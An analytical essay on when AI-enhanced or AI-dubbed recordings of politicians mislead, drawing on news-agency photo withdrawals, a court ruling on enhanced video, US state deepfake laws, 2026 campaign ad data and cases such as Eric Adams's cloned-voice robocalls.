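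Observers soon noticed that Princess Charlotte's left hand did not line up with the sleeve of her sweater. That evening AP issued a "photo kill", a notice telling clients to delete the picture, because "it appears that the source has manipulated the image". Getty, Reuters and AFP also withdrew it, and the British agency PA Media followed the next morning. The Princess of Wales then apologised. "Like many amateur photographers, I do occasionally experiment with editing," she wrote in a statement quoted in *Kate apologises after five news agencies withdraw manipulated family photo* (Tobitt, 2024).

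The agencies' decision is easier to defend if the photograph was a record. It is hard to justify if only a change of meaning counts, because a tidier sleeve would not alter what anyone concluded about the family, and Melley notes that nobody suggested the picture was fake. But the public wanted to know whether the princess was well, and this was the first official photograph of her since the operation. Once picture editors had found one altered spot, they could not tell from the picture alone whether there were others, so they could no longer vouch for it, even without showing that she had retouched her own face.

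The strict rule also did harm. The photograph may have been accurate about her health, and withdrawing it gave people another reason to speculate. The palace would have done better to release an unedited photograph, even one with a crooked sleeve.

### Enhanced video in a murder trial

The agencies did not have the original photograph, but in *State v. Puloka* the court had the original video and the judge still refused to let jurors see an enhanced version.

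Washington State charged Joshua Puloka with three counts of murder after a shooting at a bar in 2021. He said he had tried to calm the situation, fired in self-defence and killed the three people unintentionally, according to Quimbee's *State v. Puloka*. A bystander had filmed ten seconds of the shooting on a phone, and the unaltered video was already in evidence. The defence also wanted to show a version enhanced with Topaz Labs software. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* reports that the defence's expert argued the original had low resolution and a lot of motion blur.

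The judge applied the *Frye* test, which requires that the relevant experts generally accept a scientific method. Filmmakers use Topaz widely, but the judge held that the relevant experts were forensic video analysts, who had not accepted it, according to Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?*. In the ruling, dated March 29, 2024, the judge wrote that the software uses "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown". The judge also expected the video to confuse the issues and muddle eyewitness testimony, and thought arguments over how the software worked could become a "trial within a trial".

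Invented detail is especially dangerous in a self-defence case. Jurors may need to know whether a blurred hand was empty, and an upscaler that sharpens the hand has to show it as either empty or holding something. The hand would then look clear in the enhanced version even though the camera recorded little detail there.

The court excluded the video even though the defence had openly presented it as enhanced. This supports the strict view better than the palace photograph does, because nobody had hidden anything and the original was available for comparison. But the decision comes from a single trial court, and it depended on whether analysts accepted the method. Newman (2024), in *Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence*, reports that leaders of the American Bar Association's Litigation Section supported the ruling but expected courts might eventually accept similar technology.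 Most consumer enhancement tools have never been validated for forensic use, according to Criminal Legal News. If analysts tested a tool and could state its error rate, a later judge might admit its output. The ruling therefore supports a ban on unproven reconstruction in court, not on all reconstruction. Even the head of Topaz Labs told anlen and Cizek to be cautious about using enhancement on evidence.

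### The White House's arrest photograph

On January 22, 2026, federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer in Minnesota, over a protest at a church against immigration enforcement. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a photograph of the arrest in which Levy Armstrong looked calm. The White House then posted a version of the photograph in which she was crying. The altered version was highly realistic and had no watermark or other sign of alteration, according to NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*.

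A senior official confirmed the alteration to NBC News and called the picture a "meme" (Tech Newsday, *White House confirms altered image of Minnesota protester shared as meme*, 2026). Kaelan Dorr, the deputy communications director, answered critics on X: "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." The next day, Levy Armstrong released her own video of the arrest (AP, 2026).

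This was an attack on the person in the picture, so it is also wrong on the consent view. It is relevant here because calling the picture a "meme" implies that viewers should have taken it as commentary rather than as a record. That defence does not work for a realistic photograph of a real arrest, posted on an official account the day it happened, with a caption announcing the arrest and nothing to indicate that the tears were a joke. It might work for the cartoonlike AI images that the administration often shares, which Fortune (2026) contrasts with this one.

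People could prove the alteration quickly because Noem had already posted the original. Google's detection tool was less help. According to The Intercept (2026), it first indicated that Google's AI had manipulated the crying picture, but in a later test it classified the picture as authentic. If the White House had held the only copy of the original, the public would have had only an unreliable detector and Levy Armstrong's word to rely on.

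### Cameras and restoration

Modern cameras alter the pictures they take, but the strict view seems to assume that a camera delivers an unaltered record. World Press Photo accepts phone pictures only if they were taken in standard mode. This excludes portrait mode, panorama mode and HDR, which combines several exposures to keep detail in both bright and dark areas. Glyn Dewis' *Focus Stacking, AI and What Counts as a Photograph* objects that a fair amount of "ordinary, honest photography" fails this test. An HDR picture of the mayor in front of a bright window may be closer to what people in the room saw than a standard-mode picture. Phones also sharpen pictures and reduce noise in standard mode.

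Supporters of the strict view can answer that HDR uses light from the scene, whereas generative fill uses patterns learned from other pictures. The difference is real, but AI noise reduction falls between the two, because the software has learned from other pictures what noise looks like and what probably lies under it. World Press Photo lets a jury decide how much processing is too much, with the camera's own file available for comparison, but a resident watching the mayor's speech has no jury and no original file to check.

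Restoration is a stronger objection to this view because it can make a record more useful. Suppose traffic noise drowns out a mayor's answer to a question about rents. A resident with poor hearing may be unable to follow the original but could learn a lot from a cleaned-up version, even if a generative tool invented some of the words. The mayor's office could publish both versions with a transcript that marks the doubtful words. The transcript might also contain errors, but readers would not mistake it for the original audio.

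A restored version can do harm once it circulates without the original. anlen and Cizek describe an AI-upscaled still of Ghislaine Maxwell, taken from a low-quality video of her deposition that was shot from a distance. People on social media compared the face with other photographs and claimed that the woman in the video was someone else. Hany Farid, a media forensics expert, said the differences probably came from both invented detail and lens distortion. Whoever sharpened the still may only have wanted a better look, but the result led people to doubt a genuine recording.

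### When a clip is both promotion and record

Politicians' offices mostly publish promotional material, and nobody expects a campaign film to meet the standards of a photojournalism contest. A mayor's staff could reasonably say that their job is to present the mayor well, and that reporters can take their own photos and video.

The same photo or clip often serves as both a message and a factual record. The princess's photograph was a Mother's Day greeting and also an answer to rumours about her health. The mayor's office posts the speech as promotion, but the local paper may quote from it, and residents who missed the meeting will use it to find out what the mayor promised, so the office can't decide for them that it is only an advertisement.

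The best guide to which use matters more is probably whether other recordings exist. If a television crew filmed the housing meeting, people can check the office's version against the crew's. If few people attended and only one phone was recording, the office's file is the record, whatever the office calls it. The consultants' framework uses a similar test to separate argument from evidence, though it accepts news reports in place of a second recording.

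Presentation also affects whether people treat a clip as a record. They are more likely to do so with a continuous shot captioned with a date and place than with a montage set to music with a slogan, which looks like promotion. Timing has a similar effect when a picture is released while the public is arguing about what it shows. Smoothing the mayor's face in a holiday greeting may not affect any dispute, but the same retouching during a dispute about the mayor's health alters the evidence people are using to resolve it.

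The strict rule is hard to justify for every video a politician posts, but it suits the only recording of a public event. The mayor's office can still get most of what it wants honestly. If the mayor is now ready to promise 500 homes, the office can film a new statement in good light, without the hum, and label it with today's date.

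## Political advertising law and the free-speech objection

If the mayor is running for re-election and the campaign turns the speech into an advertisement, state law may require a label on it. Dale Leal (2026) reported in late October, in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, that the United States has no federal law on AI in political advertising. By July 2026, 31 states had their own laws, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. Legislators wrote them mostly with attacks on opponents in mind, so the laws fit awkwardly when candidates edit recordings of themselves.

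Many of the laws apply only close to an election, most commonly within 90 days, though Texas uses 30 days. They would usually not cover a video that the mayor's office posts a year before the vote.

### What the federal agencies have done

In 2023, the advocacy group Public Citizen petitioned the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the campaign finance laws, for a rule on deceptive AI advertisements. The commission declined to write one in September 2024, saying that an existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" applies whatever technology a campaign uses. That ban prohibits candidates from pretending to speak for another candidate or party in a way that damages them. It does not cover a mayor who misleads voters by changing "hope to" to "will," because the mayor is not pretending to speak for anyone else.

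The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone calls, has gone a little further. In January 2024, just before New Hampshire's presidential primary, the political consultant Steve Kramer arranged automated calls that used a clone of President Biden's voice to urge Democrats not to vote. On February 8, the FCC ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, so a campaign needs people's prior consent to call their mobile phones with one, except in emergencies. The FCC later fined Kramer $6 million for faking the caller ID.

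This consent comes from the listener, not the person whose voice the software copies. The Act already required it for ordinary prerecorded messages, so a Spanish call in the mayor's cloned voice needs the same permission as a recording of the mayor's real voice. The ruling protects people from unwanted calls, but a listener who has agreed to receive them may still think the mayor speaks Spanish.

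In July 2024 the FCC proposed on-air announcements for AI-generated content in political advertisements on radio and television. As of September 2026 there was still no federal requirement for an AI disclaimer, according to *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) by the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks election advertising.

### How state laws define an alteration

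State laws take three main forms, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Most require a disclaimer. Some prohibit realistic impersonations meant to deceive voters. Others, such as those in Montana and Virginia, give people a property-like right in their face and voice, so a candidate can sue over an unauthorized imitation. MultiState counts four states, including Maryland, Minnesota and Texas, that prohibit deceptive political deepfakes even with a disclaimer.

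The definitions matter more than these categories for somebody who starts with a genuine recording. The table compares four of them.

| Law | What it covers | Minor edits | If the candidate shown approved the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 2839 (blocked) | Digitally created or modified media that a reasonable person would wrongly take for an authentic record | Excludes "minor modifications" that do not significantly change the content or meaning | A candidate's false portrayal of themselves needs a label |
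| Louisiana, Act 806 | Content "created or materially altered" by AI that portrays a candidate | Depends on "materially", which no court has interpreted | The duty covers the candidate's own campaign |
| Washington | Realistic but false media that gives a "fundamentally different" understanding or impression from the original | Outside the definition | The definition still applies, but the law gives the candidate shown the right to sue |
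| Minnesota | Media that seems to show speech or conduct that did not happen, made largely by technical means | Outside the definition if speech and conduct stay the same | No offence |

California's AB 2839 is the most useful of the four here, even though a court has blocked it. Its examples of minor modifications include changes to brightness and contrast and the removal of background noise, so the mayor's campaign could have removed the hum without a label. The law also let candidates portray themselves doing or saying something they did not do or say, provided they added a statement that the material "has been manipulated". The mayor's approval of "we will build 500 homes" would not have removed the need for that statement. Read literally, the clause also covers the Spanish dub, since the mayor never said those words in Spanish.

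Washington's definition comes closest to a reasonable-viewer test, because it compares the viewer's impression of the edited version with the impression the original would have given. The two must differ "fundamentally", a high standard that the rewritten pledge might meet but a missing pause almost certainly would not. Google's rules for election advertisers make a similar allowance for edits that do not affect an advertisement's claims.

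Louisiana's law is newer and broader. Act 806 took effect on August 1, 2026, after fabricated videos of candidates circulated in a Republican Senate primary. It covers flattering material as well as attacks, according to AAF Shreveport-Bossier, an advertising trade group in the state. Breaking the disclosure rule is a crime only if the person intended to injure a candidate's reputation or deceive a voter, and the maximum penalty is a $2,000 fine and two years in prison. A press officer is unlikely to be prosecuted for smoothing the mayor's skin out of habit, but might be for doing it to hide an illness.

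The trade group's advice shows how an undefined term can lead cautious people to label more than they need to. The group tells members that candidate advertisements need a disclosure if AI tools played any part in production, and lists retouching and voice cleanup as examples. A few lines later, it limits the advice to edits that change what the content shows. A campaign that followed the first version would label a recorded speech because AI had removed background hum, though the Act probably does not require this.

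Under Minnesota's law, distributing a deepfake is an offence only if it was made without the consent of the person shown. WashU Law's *Regulating AI in Political Media* accordingly describes the law as a ban on "unauthorized" deepfakes. A rival who rewrote the mayor's pledge in a video could face prosecution, but the mayor could make the same change without breaking this law. Either video would give voters the same false belief about what the mayor had said.

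The enlarged crowd exposes a different gap. Minnesota's definition covers an individual's speech or conduct, and AB 2839's rule about candidates covered what the candidate did or said. Adding three hundred people to the hall changes neither the mayor's words nor actions. A court might decide that speaking to a full hall is different conduct from speaking to an empty one, but this isn't obvious from the texts. Louisiana's wording handles the case better because it applies when AI has materially altered content that portrays a candidate. None of the four laws singles out flattering retouching, which Indonesia's Constitutional Court addressed in a 2025 ruling on candidates' photographs.

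Even where a law covers a candidate's own edits, it may be hard to enforce. According to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, most states let the candidate shown in a deepfake sue whoever paid for the advertisement, but the mayor has no reason to sue the mayor's own campaign. A candidate's consent may therefore remove the risk of a lawsuit in some states even though the campaign still has a duty to comply with the law. California also lets other people sue, while in Maryland only the state can enforce the law.

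### The free-speech objection

Brown (2026) explains in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* that free speech is traditionally a right against government interference. The First Amendment therefore limits a legislature's power to ban an edited video, but it does not stop a news agency from refusing the video or a consultants' association from condemning it. Platforms also have some constitutional protection when they choose which posts to show, because the Supreme Court treated those choices as expression in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024).

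American courts protect political speech more strongly than almost any other kind. When a law restricts such speech because of its content, they usually apply strict scrutiny, a test few laws pass. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means available.

Speech does not lose this protection just because it is false. In the leading case, *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), Xavier Alvarez, a politician on a California water board, falsely said at a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor. A federal appeals court reversed his conviction, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision and struck down the law that had made the lie a crime. The main opinion rejected the idea that the First Amendment excludes statements just because they are false, and said that the usual remedy for false speech is true speech. It also suggested that, instead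 of punishing people for false claims, the government could publish a list of medal winners so that anyone could check a claim.

Mayors who enlarge the crowd in a picture are also lying about themselves, at least in the ordinary sense. If it is legal for a politician to falsely claim the country's highest military honour, defenders of free speech can reasonably ask why adding three hundred people to a picture should be a crime.

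People who object on free-speech grounds also worry about who would decide what is deceptive. Ohio used to let its elections commission rule on whether statements about candidates were false. In 2010 the Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, planned billboards claiming that Representative Steve Driehaus had voted for taxpayer-funded abortion by supporting President Obama's health care law. Driehaus complained to the commission, and the billboard company refused to display the advertisements after hearing from his lawyer. Voters lost the chance to judge a disputed reading of a complicated law. A federal appeals court struck down Ohio's law in 2016.

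Officials who judged edits would face similar disputes. To decide whether smoother skin misleads voters about the mayor's health, a regulator would have to judge how healthy the mayor is and how much of that shows in the mayor's face. The regulator's boss might be the mayor's ally or rival. A long investigation before an election could also harm a candidate who had done nothing wrong, because a ruling in the candidate's favour might come after the vote.

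The remaining part of the objection is that rivals can answer false speech themselves. In the Texas Senate race, Ken Paxton's campaign showed an AI-generated James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue on God and gender. Talarico publicly called such advertisements lies about a candidate, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. He went on to win, but a single race cannot show that his answer worked. The political scientist Travis Ridout also told Rogelberg that candidates may have to spend time correcting falsehoods instead of promoting their own platforms.

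This argument is weaker for enhanced recordings than for attacks, because true speech can correct an edit only if somebody has access to the truth. Talarico knew that he had never written in a Bible with a crayon, so he could deny it as soon as he saw the advertisement. A rival who missed the housing meeting does not know what the mayor said there. If the mayor's office has the only recording, the rival may have no way to answer the edited version and no reason to suspect that it needs an answer.

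The worry that officials will abuse their power does not weaken in the same way. It may be stronger for small, flattering edits, because these usually do less serious harm and require more subjective judgement.

### The rulings on California's laws and the Minnesota challenge

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, published a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement in which a clone of Harris's voice mocked her. Governor Gavin Newsom said that manipulating a voice in this way should be illegal and that he would sign a bill to make it so. He signed AB 2839 that September, and Kohls sued. The case clearly illustrates the fear that politicians will use such laws against their critics.

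In October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839. The law went far beyond defamation and fraud, covering material merely likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It allowed satire only with a label in type at least as large as any other text, which would have filled the screen on Kohls's video. Mendez thought the state had less restrictive options, including answering false videos with true information. He left in place a requirement for spoken disclosures in audio-only material, and ruled against the law again in August 2025.

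These facts have little in common with the mayor's speech, because satire depends on viewers recognising the exaggeration, while an enhanced recording works best if nobody notices the edit. The ruling still matters to candidates who alter their own recordings, because the law Mendez blocked included the clause on self-portrayal. But he had no reason to consider whether a much narrower law, applying only to candidates' undisclosed changes to their own words, could survive a free-speech challenge.

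The ruling against the other California law, AB 2655, is even less relevant to such edits. The law required large platforms to block deceptive election material and label some of the rest. Elon Musk's company X Corp. was among the challengers. Mendez struck the law down in August 2025 because it conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. The decision concerned who may be made responsible for a post, so it did not settle whether a state may require candidates to disclose edits in their own posts.

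A court has also struck down Hawaii's law. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* attributes both the California and Hawaii decisions to missing exemptions for satire. This simplifies the California case, since AB 2839 did permit labeled satire, but the practical effect was much the same because the label could ruin the satire.

Minnesota's ban has lasted longer, partly for procedural reasons. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, challenged it in 2024. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to block it while the case continued, finding that Kohls's labelled parodies fell outside the law and that Franson had waited too long to sue. Neither finding shows that the ban is constitutional. X Corp. also challenged the ban in April 2025. The First Amendment dispute was still open when WashU Law compiled its 2026 survey of state laws, and MultiState lists only California and Hawaii as states where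 courts have blocked enforcement.

Minnesota lost a similar argument in *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* in 2014, when the federal appeals court whose decisions bind the state's federal judges struck down its law against knowingly false statements about ballot questions. The state can argue that a fabricated recording differs from a false sentence because voters treat recordings as evidence. That seems to me the best argument for the ban, but it would apply equally to recordings that candidates fabricate of themselves, which Minnesota permits.

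### Whether a duty to disclose is different

Supporters of regulation reply that a label is much less of a burden than a ban, since the candidate can still publish the video. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010). The decision freed corporations to spend money on elections, but eight of the nine justices also upheld rules requiring political advertisements to identify who was responsible for them, reasoning that disclaimers do not prevent anyone from speaking.

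Sponsor disclosure is a helpful but imperfect comparison for AI labels. A line naming the sponsor identifies who is speaking, but an AI label may lead viewers to doubt the message itself. The AB 2839 decision also shows that requiring a large enough label can work like a ban.

The wording of a required disclaimer can also mislead. In *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan's new deepfake law ready?*, Hermani (2026) reported on a June 2026 advertisement by Aric Nesbitt, then a candidate for governor of Michigan. In it, an AI-generated version of the state's attorney general read a disclaimer stating that the video "depicts speech and conduct that did not occur". This was true of Nesbitt's advertisement, which showed him driving a tractor towards the governor. On the mayor's Spanish dub, the same words would suggest that the mayor never gave the speech. A state that forces candidates to publish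 a misleading disclaimer has a weaker constitutional case than one that requires "Voice translated with AI".

California's AB 2355 is closer to what the reply needs. It requires political committees to state that an advertisement was "generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", but it bans nothing. It also covers a committee's advertisements for its own candidate. The rulings against the other two California laws did not involve it, and the state's campaign regulator was still writing regulations for it in 2026. Its label would be accurate on the rewritten pledge, but viewers would not learn which words had changed.

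People who favour bans can point to experiments on deepfake warnings, which found that labels often fail to correct a false belief. Disclosure may therefore be an inadequate substitute for prohibition. This is a serious argument for banning a fabricated attack in the last week of a campaign, but it is weaker when candidates edit their own speeches, because they can publish the original next to the edited version. Requiring this would let rivals and reporters answer the edit without an official having to decide whether it was true.

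### What campaigns did in 2026

The best figures on AI use in political advertising come from the Wesleyan Media Project, which began counting AI advertisements in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026). Its October figures appeared with its *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), and Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) gives the details.

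| Count published | Advertisements | Spending | Share with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | 48% |
| September 4 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 31% |
| October 15 | 220 | More than $137 million | 27% |

The project had found less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 campaigns. After the midterms, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reported the $187 million total from the journalism institute Poynter, with 90% of the ads coming from Republican-affiliated groups.

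Some of the fall in the share of advertisements with disclaimers may reflect better detection rather than worsening behaviour. The researchers find advertisements by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and watching for AI visuals. In May their own coders had only just started, so the early count relied more heavily on advertisements that disclosed AI or had already attracted reporters. Searching for disclaimers also makes disclosed advertisements easier to find, so the true share with a label is probably below 27%.

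The 73% without disclaimers is not a rate of lawbreaking, because some states require no disclaimer and others require one only near an election or for deceptive content. In some cases, AI may also have supplied only a stock shot of a handshake, one of the uses Rogelberg mentions.

The counts also combine advertisements "generated or enhanced" with AI, without separate totals, and they underestimate both kinds. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, said in May that the project could catch obvious deepfakes but missed less obvious uses. Coders would miss edits like the mayor's missing pause or single replaced word. The figures are good evidence that AI advertising grew quickly, but they are of little use for estimating how often candidates quietly improved genuine recordings.

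Brumfiel (2026), in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere*, reported that many candidates were using AI to boost themselves as well as to attack opponents. In Michigan, the 78-year-old candidate Perry Johnson released an AI-generated advertisement in which he dodged punches from a rival. Few viewers would have taken the fight for real footage, though some might have come away with an exaggerated impression of his reflexes. By July, AI advertisements in the state had led to only one campaign finance complaint, according to Hermani.

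Voters seem less comfortable with this than consultants are. Greenwood reports that in a poll released in October by the consultants' foundation, 84% of likely voters objected to campaigns using AI to imitate their own candidate's voice. The association's framework requires no disclosure when the candidate has approved the script for such a voice. The poll undermines the assumption that voters already expect cloned voices and do not mind them. It does not establish that listeners would be deceived, however, and the First Amendment protects plenty of speech that most people dislike.

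## Does a translated speech in the speaker's own voice mislead?

Voters who dislike the idea of a campaign cloning its own candidate's voice may make an exception if the clone lets them understand the candidate. The views described so far differ more clearly on translation than on any of the mayor's other requests. The Spanish dub is acceptable under the consent view because the mayor agreed to it. It also passes a narrow test of meaning if the Spanish is accurate, and translation is a routine edit under the consultants' framework. People who want every AI alteration disclosed would insist on a notice, and those who want factual records left alone would object to presenting the dub as a recording of the meeting, since nobody in the hall heard those words.

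People disagree about whether the dub misleads because it can affect what viewers believe about both housing policy and the mayor. Viewers learn what the mayor said about housing, but they may also conclude that the mayor speaks Spanish, which is false however good the translation is.

### Eric Adams's calls to New Yorkers

On October 16, 2023, Mayor Eric Adams of New York presented the city's plan for responsible use of AI and a chatbot for small businesses. A reporter asked why the chatbot worked only in English when a quarter of New Yorkers are not proficient in it. Adams replied that the city had started making automated calls in his voice in many languages. He said people stopped him in the street "all the time" to tell him "I didn't know you speak Mandarin" (quoted from *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan for Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use*, a 2023 transcript by the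 NYC Mayor's Office).

Adams speaks only English. The city used ElevenLabs software to make the calls, which encouraged people to apply for city jobs or attend events such as concerts. The effort cost about $32,000, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in Language Log's *More AI shenanigans*. According to StateScoop's *NYC Mayor Eric Adams using AI to make robocalls in other languages*, the mayor's office counted more than 5,000 calls in Spanish, 250 in Yiddish and 160 in Mandarin, plus 89 in Cantonese and 23 in Haitian Creole. The office also said it had reached almost 4 million New Yorkers by robocall since March 2022, but nearly all of those calls were not in these five languages. With so few calls in Mandarin, "all the time" was probably an exaggeration, but by the mayor's own account, some people did come to believe that he spoke it.

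*Eric Adams' revelation that he uses AI to speak in Mandarin* (Izaguirre, 2023) reported that the calls did not mention AI or explain that Adams speaks only English. At the press conference, one reporter suggested that people who heard the Yiddish call would think the mayor knew the language. Another asked whether he had told listeners that he didn't speak Mandarin. Adams said no and mocked the idea with an improvised notice: "Hi, this is Mayor Adams and I don't speak Mandarin". He left the ethics to "philosophical people" and said he had a city to run.

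Adams's main defence was that many New Yorkers had missed out on jobs and services because the city spoke to them only in English. He described people coming to hiring events because they had understood a call. This is a good reason to translate the calls, and his critics agreed. Albert Fox Cahn, who directed the privacy group Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, said the city did need announcements in all its residents' languages, but he objected to the use of Adams's voice. In the group's statement *S.T.O.P. Condemns Eric Adams' Deepfake Robocalls* (2023), he accused Adams of "making deep fakes of himself" and called the calls "a creepy vanity project". The statement refers to "dozens of languages", but the mayor's office listed only five.

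Adams also compared the calls to automated customer service, where people want an answer and don't care whether a machine gives it. The comparison doesn't address the criticism, because a synthetic voice on a bank's phone line does not lead anyone to believe something false about a particular person. The calls used an elected politician's voice, and Adams wanted people to recognise it. "Now they're able to hear my voice in their language," he said the next day, in the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Holds In-Person Media Availability* (2023). A familiar voice may well keep people on the line, but he offered no evidence that his drew more people to the hiring events than a Mandarin speaker's voice would have.

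At that second press conference, a reporter played a clone of Adams's voice praising the *New York Post* and asked whether the city was making things easier for impostors. This criticism is weaker, because impostors did not need the city's help. The reporter's clone had taken five minutes to make, and Cahn's group spent about ten minutes and $50 turning audio from the mayor's podcast into a parody of him speaking Elvish and Klingon. The city's calls could still have made impostors more convincing by getting residents used to hearing the mayor in languages he doesn't speak.

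Some of Language Log's readers saw nothing wrong with the calls. One asked how they differed from the mayor reading a phonetic translation aloud. Someone reading phonetically usually sounds like it. The accent and misplaced stresses tell listeners roughly how well the speaker knows the language, and the attempt shows that the speaker took some trouble. Another reader thought the calls weren't deceptive because Adams had fully disclosed the use of AI. But he disclosed it to reporters, and someone who picked up the phone and heard Yiddish might not have read about it.

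Whether Adams deceived anyone depends on his intentions. He may only have wanted people to come to the hiring events, in which case the calls were misleading but not deceptive. But he knew some listeners had formed a false belief and still defended sending the calls without a notice. Foreseeing a false belief is not quite the same as intending it, though the distinction is harder to defend once the speaker cites that belief as a sign of success.

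The false belief that Adams spoke Spanish probably did little harm at a hiring event, since the jobs were real. It matters more to people's opinion of him as mayor. More than 1.5 million New Yorkers speak Spanish at home, and earlier mayors made an effort to learn it. Bill de Blasio studied it in graduate school. Michael Bloomberg took lessons at City Hall, and a popular Twitter account mocked his Spanish. Adams said that de Blasio "butchers" the language. A voter who admires that effort might have credited Adams with learning Spanish when software had translated his speech.

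### What other audiences knew

| Speaker | What people heard | What they could learn about the dub |
|---|---|---|
| Manoj Tiwari, 2020 | A campaign message in Haryanvi, then one in English | Apparently nothing from the party before the vote |
| Javier Milei, 2024 | A Spanish speech in English, with matching lips | Commenters on X discussed the AI |
| Narendra Modi, 2023 to 2026 | Speeches and radio addresses in up to 11 other languages | He told one audience, and his followers on X, about the AI |
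| Volodymyr Zelenskyy, 2025 | A three-language interview, all in English by default | The host explained it in a spoken introduction |

The Tiwari videos are the clearest case of deception. Tiwari was a leader of the Bharatiya Janata Party in Delhi. On the day before the city's February 2020 election, 44-second videos of him attacking the city's government spread on WhatsApp. According to VICE's *We've Just Seen the First Use of Deepfakes in an Indian Election* (2020), the party's social media team had hired a company called The Ideaz Factory to reach migrant workers who speak Haryanvi, a dialect of Hindi that Tiwari did not know. The company could not yet clone a voice well enough, so it paid a dubbing artist to impersonate him and used software trained on his speeches to redraw his lips.

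These videos used a new script approved by the party, although people often describe them as translations. The Logical Indian's *Manoj Tiwari's Fabricated Video Was Not 'Deepfake', But Definitely Fake* (2020) explains that the company started with an old clip in which Tiwari talked about a citizenship law. The videos therefore misrepresented both what he had said and the language he had said it in. Neelkant Bakshi, who helped run the party's social media in Delhi, said the technique let it "convincingly approach" voters whose language the candidate didn't speak. He was pleased that women in one WhatsApp group had found it heartening to hear their leader speak their language. The campaign thus presented the women's false belief that Tiwari was speaking their language as a benefit.

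Bakshi, a party official, estimated that the videos reached about 15 million people through 5,800 WhatsApp groups, but not everyone in a group watches the videos posted there. The rival party won the election anyway, according to MIT's summary of the case. A few viewers noticed something odd about Tiwari's mouth, but staff at the Indian fact-checking site AltNews could not tell that the videos were fake when VICE showed them.

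Javier Milei's case is different because somebody else published the dub. The Argentine president spoke in Spanish at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024. Aaron Slodov, an American technology executive, then posted an English version made with software from the company HeyGen, and it had 75 million views on X within weeks. Combs (2024) reports in *Why the AI translation of Javier Milei's WEF speech continues to dazzle* that many commenters found it both amazing and terrifying, so they evidently knew they were watching AI. People who later saw a copy without the comments may not have known. HeyGen says on its marketing page *Video Translation* that Milei himself used the tool "in real-time", which does not match Combs's account of the viral clip.

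HeyGen also advertises that Milei kept "his own accent". The accent makes the dub sound more like him, but it may also make viewers more likely to believe, wrongly, that he gave the speech in English. They might doubt that an Argentine economist speaks English like a Londoner, but they would expect him to have an Argentine accent.

Narendra Modi has been more open. In December 2023 India's prime minister gave a speech in Hindi in Varanasi while Bhashini, a government translation system, turned it into Tamil for part of the audience. *What Is Bhashini, The AI Tool That PM Modi Used?* (Rizwan, 2023) reports that he told them AI was doing this and called it "a new beginning". In March 2024 his dubbed speeches appeared on eight X accounts, one for each language, and Republic World's *AI Dubs PM Modi's Republic Summit 2024 Speech in 8 Languages* (2024) quotes a post in which he told followers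 that the translations used AI. By October 2025 his monthly radio address was available in ten regional languages and English, in an AI version of his voice, according to IANS's *PM Modi's 'Mann Ki Baat' now available in regional languages*. Not everyone who hears the programme will have seen news reports about the technology, but most Indian adults have heard Modi speak Hindi for years and would probably guess that the translated voice is artificial.

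Modi's party, the BJP, also had electoral reasons to dub him. NDTV reported that four of the first eight languages were southern, and that the BJP had won only 29 of 129 southern seats in the 2019 election. Wanting votes does not make a translation deceptive, since politicians have long translated leaflets for the same reason. The same tool can also mislead in one language and be harmless in another. Modi grew up speaking Gujarati, so listeners who conclude from the Gujarati version that he speaks the language are right.

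Lex Fridman, an American podcaster, gave his audience the fullest explanation. In his January 2025 interview with Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, they switched between Ukrainian, Russian and English. YouTube viewers heard everything in English unless they chose another track. According to the podcast's *Transcript for Volodymyr Zelenskyy*, Fridman said in the introduction that the president was "far from fluent" in English and that ElevenLabs had helped make the overdub with "a mix of AI and humans". He also explained how to find the original audio.

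Even this notice was easy to miss, because it came after about three and a half minutes of highlights and just after Fridman had invited viewers to skip straight to the conversation. Anyone who skipped ahead, or saw only a short clip on social media, did not get the explanation.

### Errors that the speaker cannot hear

Even if the mayor's office tells viewers that the mayor speaks no Spanish, they still need an accurate translation, and the mayor can't judge whether they got one. Mistakes accumulate as the software transcribes the speech, translates the transcript and speaks the translation. Suppose, for illustration, that each step handled 98% of sentences correctly and the errors were independent. About 94% of the sentences would come through all three steps intact, which means roughly one error in a two-minute speech of 20 sentences. A high average accuracy is not very reassuring, because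 the error might be in the greeting or in the number of homes.

Commitments are especially easy to get wrong, because languages distinguish hope, expectation and obligation in different ways. The ambiguous *esperamos construir* is one example, and "should" is another. When the mayor says the homes "should be ready by May", that is a forecast, but a Spanish version with *deben estar listas* can sound like a requirement. Neither version contains a mistake that a quick check would catch.

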